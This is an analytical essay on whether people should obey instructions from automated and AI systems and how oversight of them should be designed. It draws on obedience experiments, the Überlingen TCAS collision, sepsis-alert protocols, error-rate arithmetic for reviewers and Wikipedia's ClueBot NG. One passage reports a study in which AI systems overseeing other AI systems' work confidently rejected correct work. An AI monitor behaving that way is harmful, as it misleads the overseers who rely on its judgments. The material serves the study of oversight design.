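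Sidney Scott-Sharoni's doctoral research, described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend*, found that people were less influenced by AI agents that seemed more human. This suggests that designers can't make an AI system more legitimate just by giving it a friendly voice. In one experiment, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the agent, the less often they changed their answers. In another, about moral choices such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you, people preferred the humanlike voice but listened more to the robotic one. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, which Georgia Tech defines as seeing machines as more objective than people. The term more often means accepting a machine's output without enough checking.

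Changing a trivia answer is closer to taking advice than to obeying an order. The experiment that came closest to testing directives simulated a self-driving car, and people did not consistently obey either kind of agent. The finding is also hard to reconcile with a study in which people obeyed a robot security guard more when they thought it more humanlike. A robotic voice may help when someone wants an objective answer, but it is less clear that it helps when a machine has to give an order.

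### Following a robot out of a fire

The best-known older result comes from a 2016 study by Robinette and colleagues of whether people would follow a robot's directions during a building evacuation. Science in Poland reports that most people followed the robot even when it chose a dark room with no visible exit.

People leaving a burning building want to follow good directions, have little time to look for another way out, and may assume that whoever installed a guide robot gave it information they lack. Their behaviour therefore probably reflects trust in the robot's information more than acceptance of its right to command. This differs from the pay-cut experiments, where participants had time to think and could see for themselves what was wrong with the order. If an instruction to enter a dark room is just as mistaken, the person following it may not find out until it is too late.

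### Why the results differ

The results only partly fit the idea that people obey machines on trivial matters and resist them on moral ones. The coins and the pay cuts fit that pattern, but the other experiments do not. People obeyed a human more than a robot even when the order was to rename files, which harms nobody. Giving electric shocks is far worse than recommending a small bonus, yet the researchers found no difference there. All four of the pay and bonus experiments also used an unethical order, so they cannot show whether people objected to taking that order from an AI or would have followed CompNet less whatever the order.

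Which human the AI was compared with probably explains more. ChatGPT did as well as an anonymous stranger, while CompNet did worse than a senior colleague and the file-renaming robots did worse than an experimenter in the room. People may give an AI at least as much authority as they give a stranger, but less than they give a boss or a scientist. The shock experiment is an exception, but it was small and left little room for the professor to do better than the robot.

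Small features of a setting can change obedience even when every authority is human. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 percent went to the maximum shock. That likelihood varied with how directly the experimenter gave orders, how legitimate and consistent he was, and how far he was from the volunteer, among other things. Replacing the person with a machine may change several of these factors at once, and a robot in the room is a different kind of authority from a line of text on a website.

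The experiments also differed in how much pressure they put on people to comply. The coins task had no enforcement, and people still gave up money. In the file-renaming and shock experiments, a voice urged people to continue, while in the pay-cut experiments, people imagined a supervisor who controlled their career. Because the task, the stakes and the kind of machine also varied, comparing these experiments cannot isolate the effect of enforcement or time pressure. Time pressure may well have made people in the evacuation study rely more on the robot, but the dark-room finding does not show whether they would have followed a human guide there just as readily.

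Obedience may also depend on whether people think a human approved the machine's orders. A participant taking orders from a robot in a university laboratory can assume that scientists put it there and are watching. Someone told that CompNet has ordered a cut to a single parent's salary may wonder whether any person has considered the case. These experiments do not test that difference directly, which could be done by telling only some participants that senior management had approved the machine's order. In a hospital or warehouse, the employer's backing may matter more than the robot's face or voice, because it means workers face consequences for refusing.

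### Obedience when refusal costs pay

Laboratory experiments can isolate causes that are rarely separable in a workplace. Because Suri and colleagues assigned the rule-setter at random and changed little else, they could measure fairly precisely the effect of attributing a rule to ChatGPT. Their result also shows that people can obey a rule without being threatened. An organisation should not assume that staff will ignore an AI's instruction merely because it is pointless and unenforced.

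The experiments are much weaker evidence of how many people would obey at work. Participants in the coins task received a fixed payment of $2.29 whatever they did, and obedience could cost them at most $2. A warehouse worker who refuses an instruction might lose a shift or a job. Most people probably obey more when they risk that much by refusing, and the gap between human and machine authority could shrink or disappear because the employer enforces both. The CHI 2026 map review similarly predicts that legitimacy will matter less where policy, safety rules or institutional accountability limit people's choice.

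Work also lasts longer than an experiment and involves other people. The Minecraft study took about 40 minutes, and its workers could not organise. Real workers can compare pay, learn where a system fails and find ways round it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this, citing research on workers who game algorithmic management or resist it collectively. Workers can also grow used to the system. The experiments do not show whether they would become more or less likely to obey it over months or years.

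High compliance at work is weak evidence of what people think of the AI. A naviHealth case manager under pressure to match the algorithm's forecasts might have kept to them because she trusted them, accepted her employer's right to insist, or needed the job. Her adherence rate would have been the same in all three cases.

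## When should a person be required to follow the machine?

People's willingness to obey a machine does not justify requiring them to. The best argument for sometimes requiring it comes from Raz, whose account of pre-emptive reasons explained how an order can displace a nurse's own judgment. His normal justification thesis sets out when an order should have that power. Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that an order normally should have it if the recipient would better follow the reasons she already has by treating the order as binding than by working out for herself what they require.

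A nurse wants her patient to recover, so an order that makes recovery more likely serves her. An order that just saves the hospital money serves her only if saving money is also part of her job. Raz makes an exception for choices where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. A patient's choice whether to have an operation may be one.

In *Against Deference to Authority*, Quigley (2023) distinguishes two ways authority can help people. Whoever issues an instruction may know more than the recipient, and the instruction may coordinate people, since each can act expecting the others to comply. Quigley argues that coordination alone cannot justify obedience, because a tyrant can coordinate people by threatening them. A scheduling system could likewise fill every shift and still treat the staff badly.

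At work, the alternative to an order is usually advice, which makes an order harder to justify. An order is better only if people's departures from it do more harm than good. Suppose a machine's treatment orders are right for 90 patients in 100, and a nurse working without it would be right for 80. She should clearly not ignore the machine. But suppose she can reject its output and does so 15 times, correcting nine of the ten bad orders and wrongly refusing six good ones. Then 93 patients get the right treatment. If all the mistakes are equally serious, the hospital should offer the output as advice, even though the machine is more accurate than the nurse alone.

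### Can the recipient know that she should obey?

Raz held that people must be able to know that an authority meets his conditions, because otherwise their belief in it is "haphazard". Placani takes this to mean that people could find out through reasonable inquiry.

An opaque AI system could meet this requirement, because a person can know that a machine is reliable without understanding how it works. A nurse told to draw blood may have no idea what produced the order, but a published record of tests on patients like hers could give her good grounds for obeying. She has no such grounds if the vendor keeps the record secret, nobody has collected one, or it covers very different patients.

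People can reasonably trust their doctors without monitoring every decision. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) attributes this to empirical verification, trust and aligned interests, which are often missing when organisations exercise power through computers. NaviHealth's case managers had reason to worry that interests were not aligned, because insurers saved money when patients went home early.

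Placani also objects that someone who correctly judges that she will do better by obeying has a reason to act as if the authority were legitimate, but not necessarily a reason to believe that it is. This objection matters less on a ward, where the nurse mainly has to decide what to do. Placani's point about vagueness is more troubling in practice. People may be unable to tell whether obeying has improved their decisions because it is unclear what would count as an improvement. A forecast that shortens nursing-home stays may save money but also send some patients home too weak to cope, and a case manager's own reasons may not settle how to weigh the savings against the harm.

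Quigley's objection would stand even with a good published record. Raz allows that a pharmacologist need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe to take, because she is an expert. But someone with no general expertise may happen to know a fact that makes an order wrong in her case. Quigley calls this accidental expertise. His example is a person living at the edge of a pandemic travel zone, with a suffering relative a few streets away across the boundary. She may know less than the government about epidemics and still have good reason to cross.

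Nobody can list all such exceptions in advance, and a person who has to consider whether her case is one is already doing the weighing that a binding order was meant to spare her. Raz replies that people should follow a legitimate authority's directives even when the directives are mistaken. Quigley would instead have people form a habit of obeying but stop at certain warning signs. This seems the better model for a hospital, where a nurse could learn to follow the sepsis protocol by default and to stop when she sees a dialysis catheter.

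### Why pilots follow a collision warning

Aviation has the best-developed example of people being required to follow a computer's instructions. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, applies fixed rules and is not AI in the current sense. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, calculates when each will come closest, and warns the crew if one may pass at nearly the same height.

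The US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the alert timings above 20,000 feet. Forty-eight seconds before the closest approach, a traffic advisory alerts the crew to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, a resolution advisory orders them to climb or descend. They should respond within five seconds and tell air traffic control afterwards.

The traffic advisory only provides information, and pilots must not manoeuvre based on it. The display is not precise enough to guide a manoeuvre, and the other aircraft's crew would not know what the pilots were doing. When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate the resolution advisories so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

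*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German air accident investigation bureau (BFU), argues that crews should obey TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, because a crew that stops to consult the controller may use up the time it needs to escape. The report accepts that the pilot should in principle have the final say, but says he "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". This reasoning is close to Raz's test. The report adds that the system makes sense only if crews everywhere comply.

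Pilots also had good reasons to accept the system. They are on board, so they too want to avoid a collision. Evaluations in the United States, Europe and Japan led to a revised version in 1993, which was mainly intended to reduce nuisance alerts at low altitude. At a congressional hearing in 1992, a representative of the Air Line Pilots Association called for an emergency system that pilots would trust completely and respond to "in a mandatory sense".

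### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both, and he was also moving between two workstations to guide in a late arrival. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict warning and telephones. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call him, but could not get through.

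The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot on the Tupolev objected, "It says 'climb'", and a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS orders, killing all 71 people on board.

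The controller did not know that he was contradicting the machine. TCAS did not send its orders to the ground automatically, and he missed the Boeing crew's radio report because he was dealing with the late arrival. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. The Boeing's crew descended faster when TCAS ordered them to, and BFU found that this reduced the height difference between the aircraft. They died even though they had followed the system's instructions, because those instructions were safe only if both crews followed them.

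No clear rule required the Tupolev's crew to follow TCAS. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation standards, described TCAS as an aid and left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. In another document, ICAO warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a resolution advisory, but the warning was in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. In its guide, the manufacturer called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow TCAS when the two conflicted.

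The airlines had resolved this contradiction in opposite ways, and each crew did what its training required. The Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions. The Boeing operator trained its pilots, based on FAA guidance, to follow a resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would be unsafe or they could see the other aircraft and be sure of staying clear.

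Regulators had an earlier warning in January 2001, when a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Just after the descent began, the plane's TCAS ordered a climb, but the crew kept following the controller. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own TCAS had ordered. The 747's crew dived abruptly to avoid a collision, seriously injuring nine people.

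After Überlingen, ICAO strengthened its procedures to stress that pilots should follow resolution advisories and never manoeuvre against them. It also set a new standard for what airlines' operations manuals must include about collision avoidance. ICAO's council adopted the changes in March 2003, and they took effect that November.

TCAS could reverse its orders if a crew went the wrong way, but only under strict conditions. For example, at least nine seconds had to have passed since the first order, and at least four had to remain before the predicted collision. BFU found that the conditions for a reversal were not met at Überlingen. A new version, published in June 2008, allowed more reversals when two aircraft were climbing or descending together. By then, ICAO's stricter rules had been in force for more than four years, so regulators had required crews to obey TCAS despite this limitation.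 Letting each crew decide how far to trust TCAS in the meantime would have left in place the danger that caused the collision.

### Displays that inform and displays that command

Ice on an aircraft is a different problem, because the crew may have more time and does not need to coordinate with anyone else. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two kinds of display on 27 commercial pilots. Nine had a status display showing where the ice was, nine had a command display recommending what to do, and nine had neither. Each flew 20 simulated landing approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with none. The displays were right 70 percent of the time.

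Accurate information helped pilots with both displays, and inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots with no aid. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the wider research project and reports how often pilots stalled, meaning that the iced wing or tail lost lift. The stall rate was 30 percent without an aid, 18 percent with accurate information and 89 percent with inaccurate information.

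If these rates held throughout, pilots using the aid would have stalled about 39 percent of the time (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more often than pilots with no aid. The aid would have had to be right about 83 percent of the time for the two groups to stall equally often. This estimate is rough because the groups were small and pilots might trust a more reliable aid more, and so react worse to its remaining mistakes.

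The published stall rates do not distinguish between the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information was especially harmful when it came as a command or when the icing was unfamiliar. A pilot who sees "ice on the tail" still has to choose a response, and while doing so may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as if it had ice there. A command lets her act without making that choice. The command display only recommended actions, and a rule requiring pilots to follow it would probably have made its inaccurate commands more dangerous.

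Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable to command displays in high-risk fields, including medicine, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Requiring perfect reliability for every command is too strict, since a pilot 35 seconds from a collision has little time to work out a response from a description of the problem. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, suggest that a command display may be better, even if it is sometimes wrong, when pilots must respond immediately. They prefer a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. A mistaken collision order could also have such consequences, so urgency does not excuse an organisation from testing the commands its system gives.

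### Conditions for a binding instruction

An organisation needs a reason to give an order rather than advice. The clearest reasons are that people have too little time to think, or that others are relying on them to act in a particular way. Another could be evidence that people usually make things worse when they depart from the advice.

A requirement to follow the machine must meet four conditions, whatever the reason for it. The task should be narrow enough for testers to tell whether an instruction was right. The organisation should have compared how well people do when they follow the instructions with how well they do when they are free to depart from them. It should know where the system stops working. It should also teach people the exceptions beforehand, because someone with seconds to act cannot search for them.

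Suppose a hospital requires nurses to start intravenous fluids after every sepsis alert unless a doctor excuses them. The hospital knows how often the alert correctly identifies sepsis but has never studied what happens to patients who receive the fluids. In a real case, Adam Hart refused a similar order for a patient with a dialysis catheter.

| Condition | TCAS resolution advisory | Fluids after every sepsis alert |
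|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Climb or descend to avoid a collision | Treat a patient whose other illnesses may change the right treatment |
| Measured reliability | Authorities evaluated it in use, and engineers revised it | The hospital has measured the alert but not the results of the treatment |
| Little time | About 35 seconds | Usually enough time to examine the patient |
| Coordination | The other crew relies on the opposite manoeuvre | Other patients do not depend on this one receiving fluids |
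| Tested limits | Investigators and engineers studied its failures | Nobody has tested the rule on patients with kidney failure |
| Known exceptions | Pilots may refuse an unsafe manoeuvre | The protocol lists none |

The alert may still be valuable, because sepsis can kill quickly and a nurse might otherwise miss it. But the alert's accuracy supports an order to check for sepsis much better than an order to give fluids. Fluids could harm even a patient who does have sepsis if her kidneys are failing.

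The hospital could therefore require a nurse to examine every flagged patient within a few minutes, and leave the decision about fluids to her and the doctor. An unnecessary examination takes some time but rarely hurts anyone. If a later study showed that patients did better when staff always gave fluids, the hospital could make fluids compulsory for the kinds of patient in the study, with a written exception for kidney failure. It should still let a nurse stop if she sees a danger that the exceptions don't cover.

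## What must human oversight do when the AI gives the instructions?

Letting a nurse stop when she sees a danger gives her control over one patient's care at one moment. Other people decided beforehand that the software could order fluids, for which patients and with what exceptions. Afterwards, someone has to find out why she stopped and whether the rule needs to change. Otherwise, the next patient with failing kidneys depends on the next nurse noticing the catheter.

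Oversight of a system that gives orders therefore happens at three times, and different people hold the power at each.

| When | Power | Who usually holds it | What makes it real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Decide which instructions the system may issue, to whom and within what limits | The deployer's managers, advised by designers and experienced staff | Test results from similar cases, and authority to restrict the system or reject it |
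| At the moment | Refuse an instruction | The recipient | Time to look, the skill to judge, and no penalty for refusing in good faith |
| At the moment | Review an instruction or a refusal | A second person who can change it | The full case, relevant expertise and a manageable workload |
| Afterwards | Appeal | The affected person or the recipient | Knowledge of the instruction, and access to someone who can reverse it |
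| Afterwards | Audit | Someone independent of the team running the system | Records of instructions, refusals and outcomes |
| Afterwards | Change the rules | The managers who set them | Authority over the system, and a duty to answer complaints |

Each power depends on some mix of information, time, competence, authority and protection from reprisal, and the absence of just one can make the power useless. If the allegations against Cigna are true, its doctors had the authority to reject a denial but no time to read the file. Melissa Beebe had the competence to doubt a sepsis alert but believed she had neither the authority to refuse it nor protection if she did.

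*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight first as a problem of organisational design and then as one of interface design. Overseers should know that they may override the system, and their training should include cases it got wrong. Overriding it should not damage their careers, even where managers measure how many cases each overseer handles. When making a decision, overseers should be able to see the system's confidence level, the factors behind its output and its limits.

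Writing on AI in health is seldom specific about meaningful human control. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, reviewed 42 articles, guidelines and other records published between 2016 and 2021. They found 168 passages on the concept and coded each by who makes control possible, who exercises it, when, and who checks it, among other questions. On every question, they coded most passages (between 103 and 161) as "unspecified". Twenty-eight of the records discussed the concept in only a paragraph or two.

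Hille and colleagues propose dividing the work into enabling, exercising and evaluating control, in a repeating cycle. In the passages that named someone, designers were most often the people enabling control (19 passages) and clinicians the people exercising it (25). Patients had a part in exercising it in only five. Evaluation was the least developed, with just two passages naming a government authority as the evaluator. Only three passages looked at past events, although an organisation can learn from these that an instruction was wrong. The counts describe what people wrote up to 2021, so hospitals may have had better arrangements than the literature described.

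### Setting limits in advance

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers and managers can design for. The first is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Makers of automated vehicles already define an operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself. The moral version also covers where a system ought to operate. For example, a hammer can be used as a weapon, but that is not an acceptable use.

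For a sepsis protocol, the moral domain might exclude patients who have declined treatment and those whom fluids could harm. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that such boundaries will stay blurred, because people disagree about values and many values are hard to measure. They want people, not the AI, to decide when to depart from the boundaries, and to be free not to use AI at all.

Wood (2026), a philosopher writing about autonomous weapons, argues that limits set in advance can be enough for meaningful control even when nobody can intervene later. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are indoors, and can program it to switch off after an hour. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules,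 and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and he locates control in the policy loop. He points out that requiring direct human control of every attack would also rule out anti-missile defences that must react faster than people can.

Wood also denies that a controlled system must respond to all the relevant moral reasons. Suppose a thermostat cools an office just before a visit from a colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous. On his view, the owner still controls the thermostat but forgot to adjust it. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose protocol orders fluids for a patient with failing kidneys still controls the protocol, but negligently.

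It seems right that negligent control still counts as control, and this stops a hospital from pleading that the software was beyond its control. But it also means that showing a system is under control does not show that anyone should use it. Hille and colleagues warn of a "labelling gap", in which people treat the label of meaningful human control as a moral or legal justification for the system.

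Wood's argument is also harder to apply on a ward. He assumes that deployers act in good faith, know the system's limits and use it accordingly, and that the system does not keep learning once in use. An emergency department cannot choose its patients the way a commander can choose an empty field. More importantly, Wood defends systems that operate with no human present, whereas a directive always reaches a human. Adam Hart was standing beside the patient and could see her dialysis catheter. A hospital that relies only on limits set in advance is choosing to ignore what its nurses can see. It sometimes has a good reason to do so, as airlines do with collision warnings, but it needs to state that reason.

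### The power to refuse and the power to review

The second property is that people and AI have compatible understandings of the task, their roles and each other's limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a driver who believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. People can also have incompatible understandings of their roles, as when Beebe and her hospital disagreed about whether she could refuse.

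Their third property concerns the balance between what people can do, what they may do and what they answer for. Drawing on earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues, they express it as two inequalities:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have authority over something they cannot control, or responsibility for something they have no authority over. Beebe, as she understood the rules, had responsibility without authority, and a clear right to refuse would have corrected that. A manager who signs off an AI's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates already has the final say but lacks the ability to use it well, so another rule confirming his authority would change nothing. He needs time with the applications, information about how the system scored them, and enough practice to maintain his own judgment.

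*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) proposes five requirements for control in medicine, including the primacy of clinical judgment, a ban on forced automation and clinicians' continued authority. Yet it also holds that a clinician who declines, without justification, to use a tool proven to reduce errors fails in her professional duty. A right to refuse is compatible with having to explain the refusal later. But punishing every refusal that turns out to be mistaken would destroy that right, because nurses cannot know in advance which refusals those will be, and their safest course would be never to refuse.

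A second reviewer may have the full record and more expertise than the recipient, but usually has not seen the patient and may be reviewing hundreds of cases. Hille and colleagues quote a group of surgical robot researchers who say "meaningful" is there to exclude "a perfunctory validation of robotic actions" by someone without the time or grounds for an informed judgment.

### Ben Green's critique of human oversight

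Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, doubts that this kind of review usually works. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look legitimate, because agencies and vendors can point to the human in charge, which gives the public a false sense of security. Workload is part of the problem. In a Financial Times article quoted in the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), he described overseers as "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

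*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises several studies that support his first point. In one experiment, an algorithm's score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the number. Dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool, but gave it less weight over time and drifted back towards their old habits. An agency therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will always err by relying on the AI too much, or always by relying on it too little.

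Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that people can do the oversight it proposes. The public could then review both before the agency adopted the system.

One reply is that the studies show badly designed oversight failing, and that reviewers with more time and better training might do well. Green's proposal allows for this if the agency produces the evidence. A stronger reply is that institutions cannot detect every problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that supervising a system from above works at scale but detects harm to individuals late. No agency reviewing a sepsis protocol before its launch would have known about Hart's patient. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) describes "encircling" public benefits AI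 with human oversight. That image suits a system that gives orders better than the image of a single human in the loop does.

The evidence is also limited. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on the subject is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A reviewer who fails at such a task might do better in her own field, or worse at the end of a long shift. Green's case for putting the burden of proof on the deployer still holds despite this uncertainty. If nobody knows whether a particular group of reviewers can catch a system's mistakes, the agency should find out before it presents them as a safeguard.

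### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a system issues 1,000 instructions, of which 40 are wrong. Reviewers check them all, correct 60 percent of the wrong ones and overturn 5 percent of the right ones. They therefore correct 24 wrong instructions, miss 16, and overturn 48 of the 960 right ones. That leaves 16 + 48 = 64 errors, compared with 40 without review.

These reviewers override only 5 percent of the right instructions. But there are 24 right instructions for every wrong one, so even this low rate produces many mistaken overrides.

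The general condition is easy to derive. Let *e* be the share of instructions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch and correct, and *f* the share of right ones that they overturn. Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, it is

*e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

Review reduces errors only if this is smaller than *e*, which means

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

In the example, the right-hand side is 24, but the reviewers' ratio is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. With the same catch rate, they would have to overturn fewer than 2.5 percent of the correct instructions for review to do any good. If only 1 percent of the instructions were wrong, that limit would fall to about 0.6 percent. Review therefore becomes harder to justify as the machine improves, at least when people review everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops whose organisers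 made a similar point to participants. They said that organisations use AI only for tasks it does very well, which makes its errors very difficult for an overseer to detect.

The formula weights all errors equally, but some often do more harm than others. The reviewers in the example prevented 24 wrong instructions but made 48 mistaken overrides. Their review reduces total harm if carrying out a wrong instruction does more than twice as much harm as overturning a right one. A hospital might willingly delay 48 harmless drugs by ten minutes to stop 24 dangerous ones. An insurer whose reviewers wrongly overturn approvals of urgent treatment could not make the same argument.

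Reviewing fewer instructions can also help. Suppose the hospital could pick out 150 instructions that include 30 of the 40 wrong ones. The same reviewers would catch 18 of those 30 and overturn six of the 120 right ones. That would leave 22 wrong instructions and add six new mistakes, for a total of 28 errors instead of 40.

The people who receive the orders may be the best at picking out the cases that need review. A nurse who objects to an order often does so because of something the software missed, so the orders nurses question should be wrong more often than the rest. This gives the hospital a practical reason to make refusal easy, besides fairness to the nurse. If she expects trouble for objecting, she may keep quiet, and the reviewer loses the best available sign that a case needs attention.

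### Why the override rate proves nothing

The number of overrides alone does not show whether people are in control, though organisations sometimes offer it as evidence. Suppose a system issues 1,000 instructions, 40 of them wrong, and reviewers overturn 24. If all 24 were wrong, 16 errors remain, but if all 24 were right, there are now 64, because the reviewers missed the original 40 and added 24. The override rate is 2.4 percent in both cases. A rate of zero is just as ambiguous, since the system may have made no mistakes or nobody may have checked.

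Overall accuracy can hide problems too. The reviewers who missed all 40 wrong instructions ended with 64 errors, as many as the reviewers in the first example, who caught most of the wrong instructions but overturned 48 right ones. The reviewers who missed all 40 need to learn to recognise a bad instruction, while those in the first example are too ready to reject good ones. Psychologists call the ability to tell good instructions from bad ones sensitivity, and the amount of evidence someone wants before rejecting an instruction their criterion.

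*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a problem of the second kind in AI systems that check other AI systems' work. Across 4,551 judgments on compliance tasks, the AI overseers could always see the evidence against faulty work. Showing them an elaborate record of the steps behind the work did not make them miss more errors, but it led some of them to confidently reject correct work. Adding a single label removed only part of this effect. The result concerns language models and may not carry over to people. It matters to an organisation that wants software to do the reviewing, because a fuller record of the machine's reasoning could increase mistaken overrides.

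The more familiar worry about human reviewers is that they accept too much. In "false confirmation", a clinician makes a wrong assessment, the AI agrees, and she takes the agreement as proof. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that this affects 5 to 30 percent of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are. Explaining the AI's reasoning did little to reduce the problem. Asking clinicians to form their own view first would not prevent it either, because they had already done so, but adding a second person who tends to make different mistakes might.

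*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways to help people judge an AI they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one of its two studies, participants checked long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 by researching them online, and one group also received guidance from the same model on how to do the research. The researchers concluded that it is difficult to give such judges meaningful help. An organisation should be particularly wary of letting the system that issued an instruction also guide the person checking it, because the guidance and the instruction may have the same blind spots.

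### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The condition for useful review depends on *c* and *f*. An organisation can't work out either from ordinary records, because nobody knows which accepted instructions were wrong. It can measure both by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do something similar with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags.

A hospital could take old cases in which specialists have since agreed on the right course of action, write wrong instructions for some and right instructions for others, and mix them unmarked into the reviewers' normal work. The share of wrong instructions that reviewers reject estimates *c*, and the share of right ones they reject estimates *f*. The hospital would have to intercept the planted instructions before anyone carries them out, or run the test in a simulation.

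The test needs many cases. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 percent. The rate of mistaken overrides must be measured even more precisely because small differences matter. If reviewers overturn 10 of 200 correct instructions, that suggests a rate of 5 percent, but the true rate could also be 2.5 percent, the point at which review stopped helping in the earlier example.

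Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. Reviewers who find a mistake in every fifth case will probably look harder than reviewers who find one in every 25, so the test would overstate how many errors they normally catch. At a realistic rate of 4 percent, 200 planted errors have to be spread over 5,000 instructions. The hospital can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. To find others, it has to take a random sample of the real instructions that reviewers accepted and check what happened to the patients.

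For people who receive directives, the test should record separately whether they noticed the error and whether they refused. A nurse in a simulation might tell the researchers afterwards that she knew the fluids were wrong but gave them because the protocol required them. More training in recognising kidney failure would not help her. If many nurses notice errors but few refuse, the hospital has a problem with authority or fear of reprisal, and it will have to change its rules.

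### How Wikipedia editors won limits on a bot

The fourth property that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe requires a link between what a system does and the people whose decisions shaped it. Someone who sets a threshold or writes a protocol should be aware at the time that they are morally responsible for the results. Others should be able to trace a failure back to the decisions that led to it, which requires the organisation to record those decisions. Without such a record, an appeal may correct one case but leave the rule that caused the error in place.

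The 2010 launch of Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot, ClueBot NG, shows how complaints can affect the rule behind a decision. The bot removed volunteers' edits that it classed as vandalism. Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and three colleagues studied the launch in *When Bots Evaluate Humans* (MIS Quarterly, January 2026), analysing weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders during the bot's approval process. The University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) reports that the bot was catching about 70 percent of vandalism at the time but also overruled people who had done nothing wrong.

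The editors could not change the bot themselves, but they could complain to the committee that decided what bots were allowed to do, and the committee could take the matter to the developers. Under this pressure, the developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgments. Thatcher calls this a "bot-human-bot negotiation". According to the University of Colorado Boulder, error rates fell over time. However, a study of one launch cannot separate the effect of the complaints from improvements the developers would have made anyway.

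The discussion page from the bot's second trial, Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), has a small example of tracing. A user asked what a vandalism notice meant. A developer replied that the bot had made a mistake, probably because it did not recognise the codes that set colours on a web page. The developer added that a fix was coming, which would protect other people.

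The bot's warning did not make clear to another editor on the same page that people were allowed to undo its action. The text was harsh, and the editor worried that trying again would make the bot treat them as more of a vandal. People had the right to override the bot, but a lack of information and the fear of a penalty were enough to discourage someone from using it.

ClueBot NG mostly acted on work people had already done, which is closer to inspecting than to giving orders. Its critics were also volunteers who could argue in public and had no wages to lose. Apart from any review the law requires, a nurse or warehouse worker can seldom take a complaint to a body with the power to restrict the software. An employer could create such a body, include staff on it, and give it access to the records of refusals and the authority to suspend an instruction until someone fixes it.

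## Who answers for the harm when an instruction is followed or refused?

Suppose a hospital requires nurses to give intravenous fluids after every sepsis alert unless a doctor excuses them, and the software flags a patient with swollen ankles. His nurse fears that his heart or kidneys are failing and that the fluid will collect in his lungs, but no doctor is free. Waiting could kill him if the alert is correct, but giving the fluid could kill him if the nurse is right.

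Other people may blame the nurse, and her employer or licensing board may discipline her. A court may also find someone liable to pay compensation. Blame, discipline and liability can fall on different people. The table assumes that the hospital employs the nurse and bought the software from a developer.

| Outcome | Nurse | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right order, followed | Little exposure | Little exposure | Little exposure |
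| Right order, refused | Blame, discipline and perhaps a negligence claim | Liability for her negligence, or for leaving her without a doctor | Almost none |
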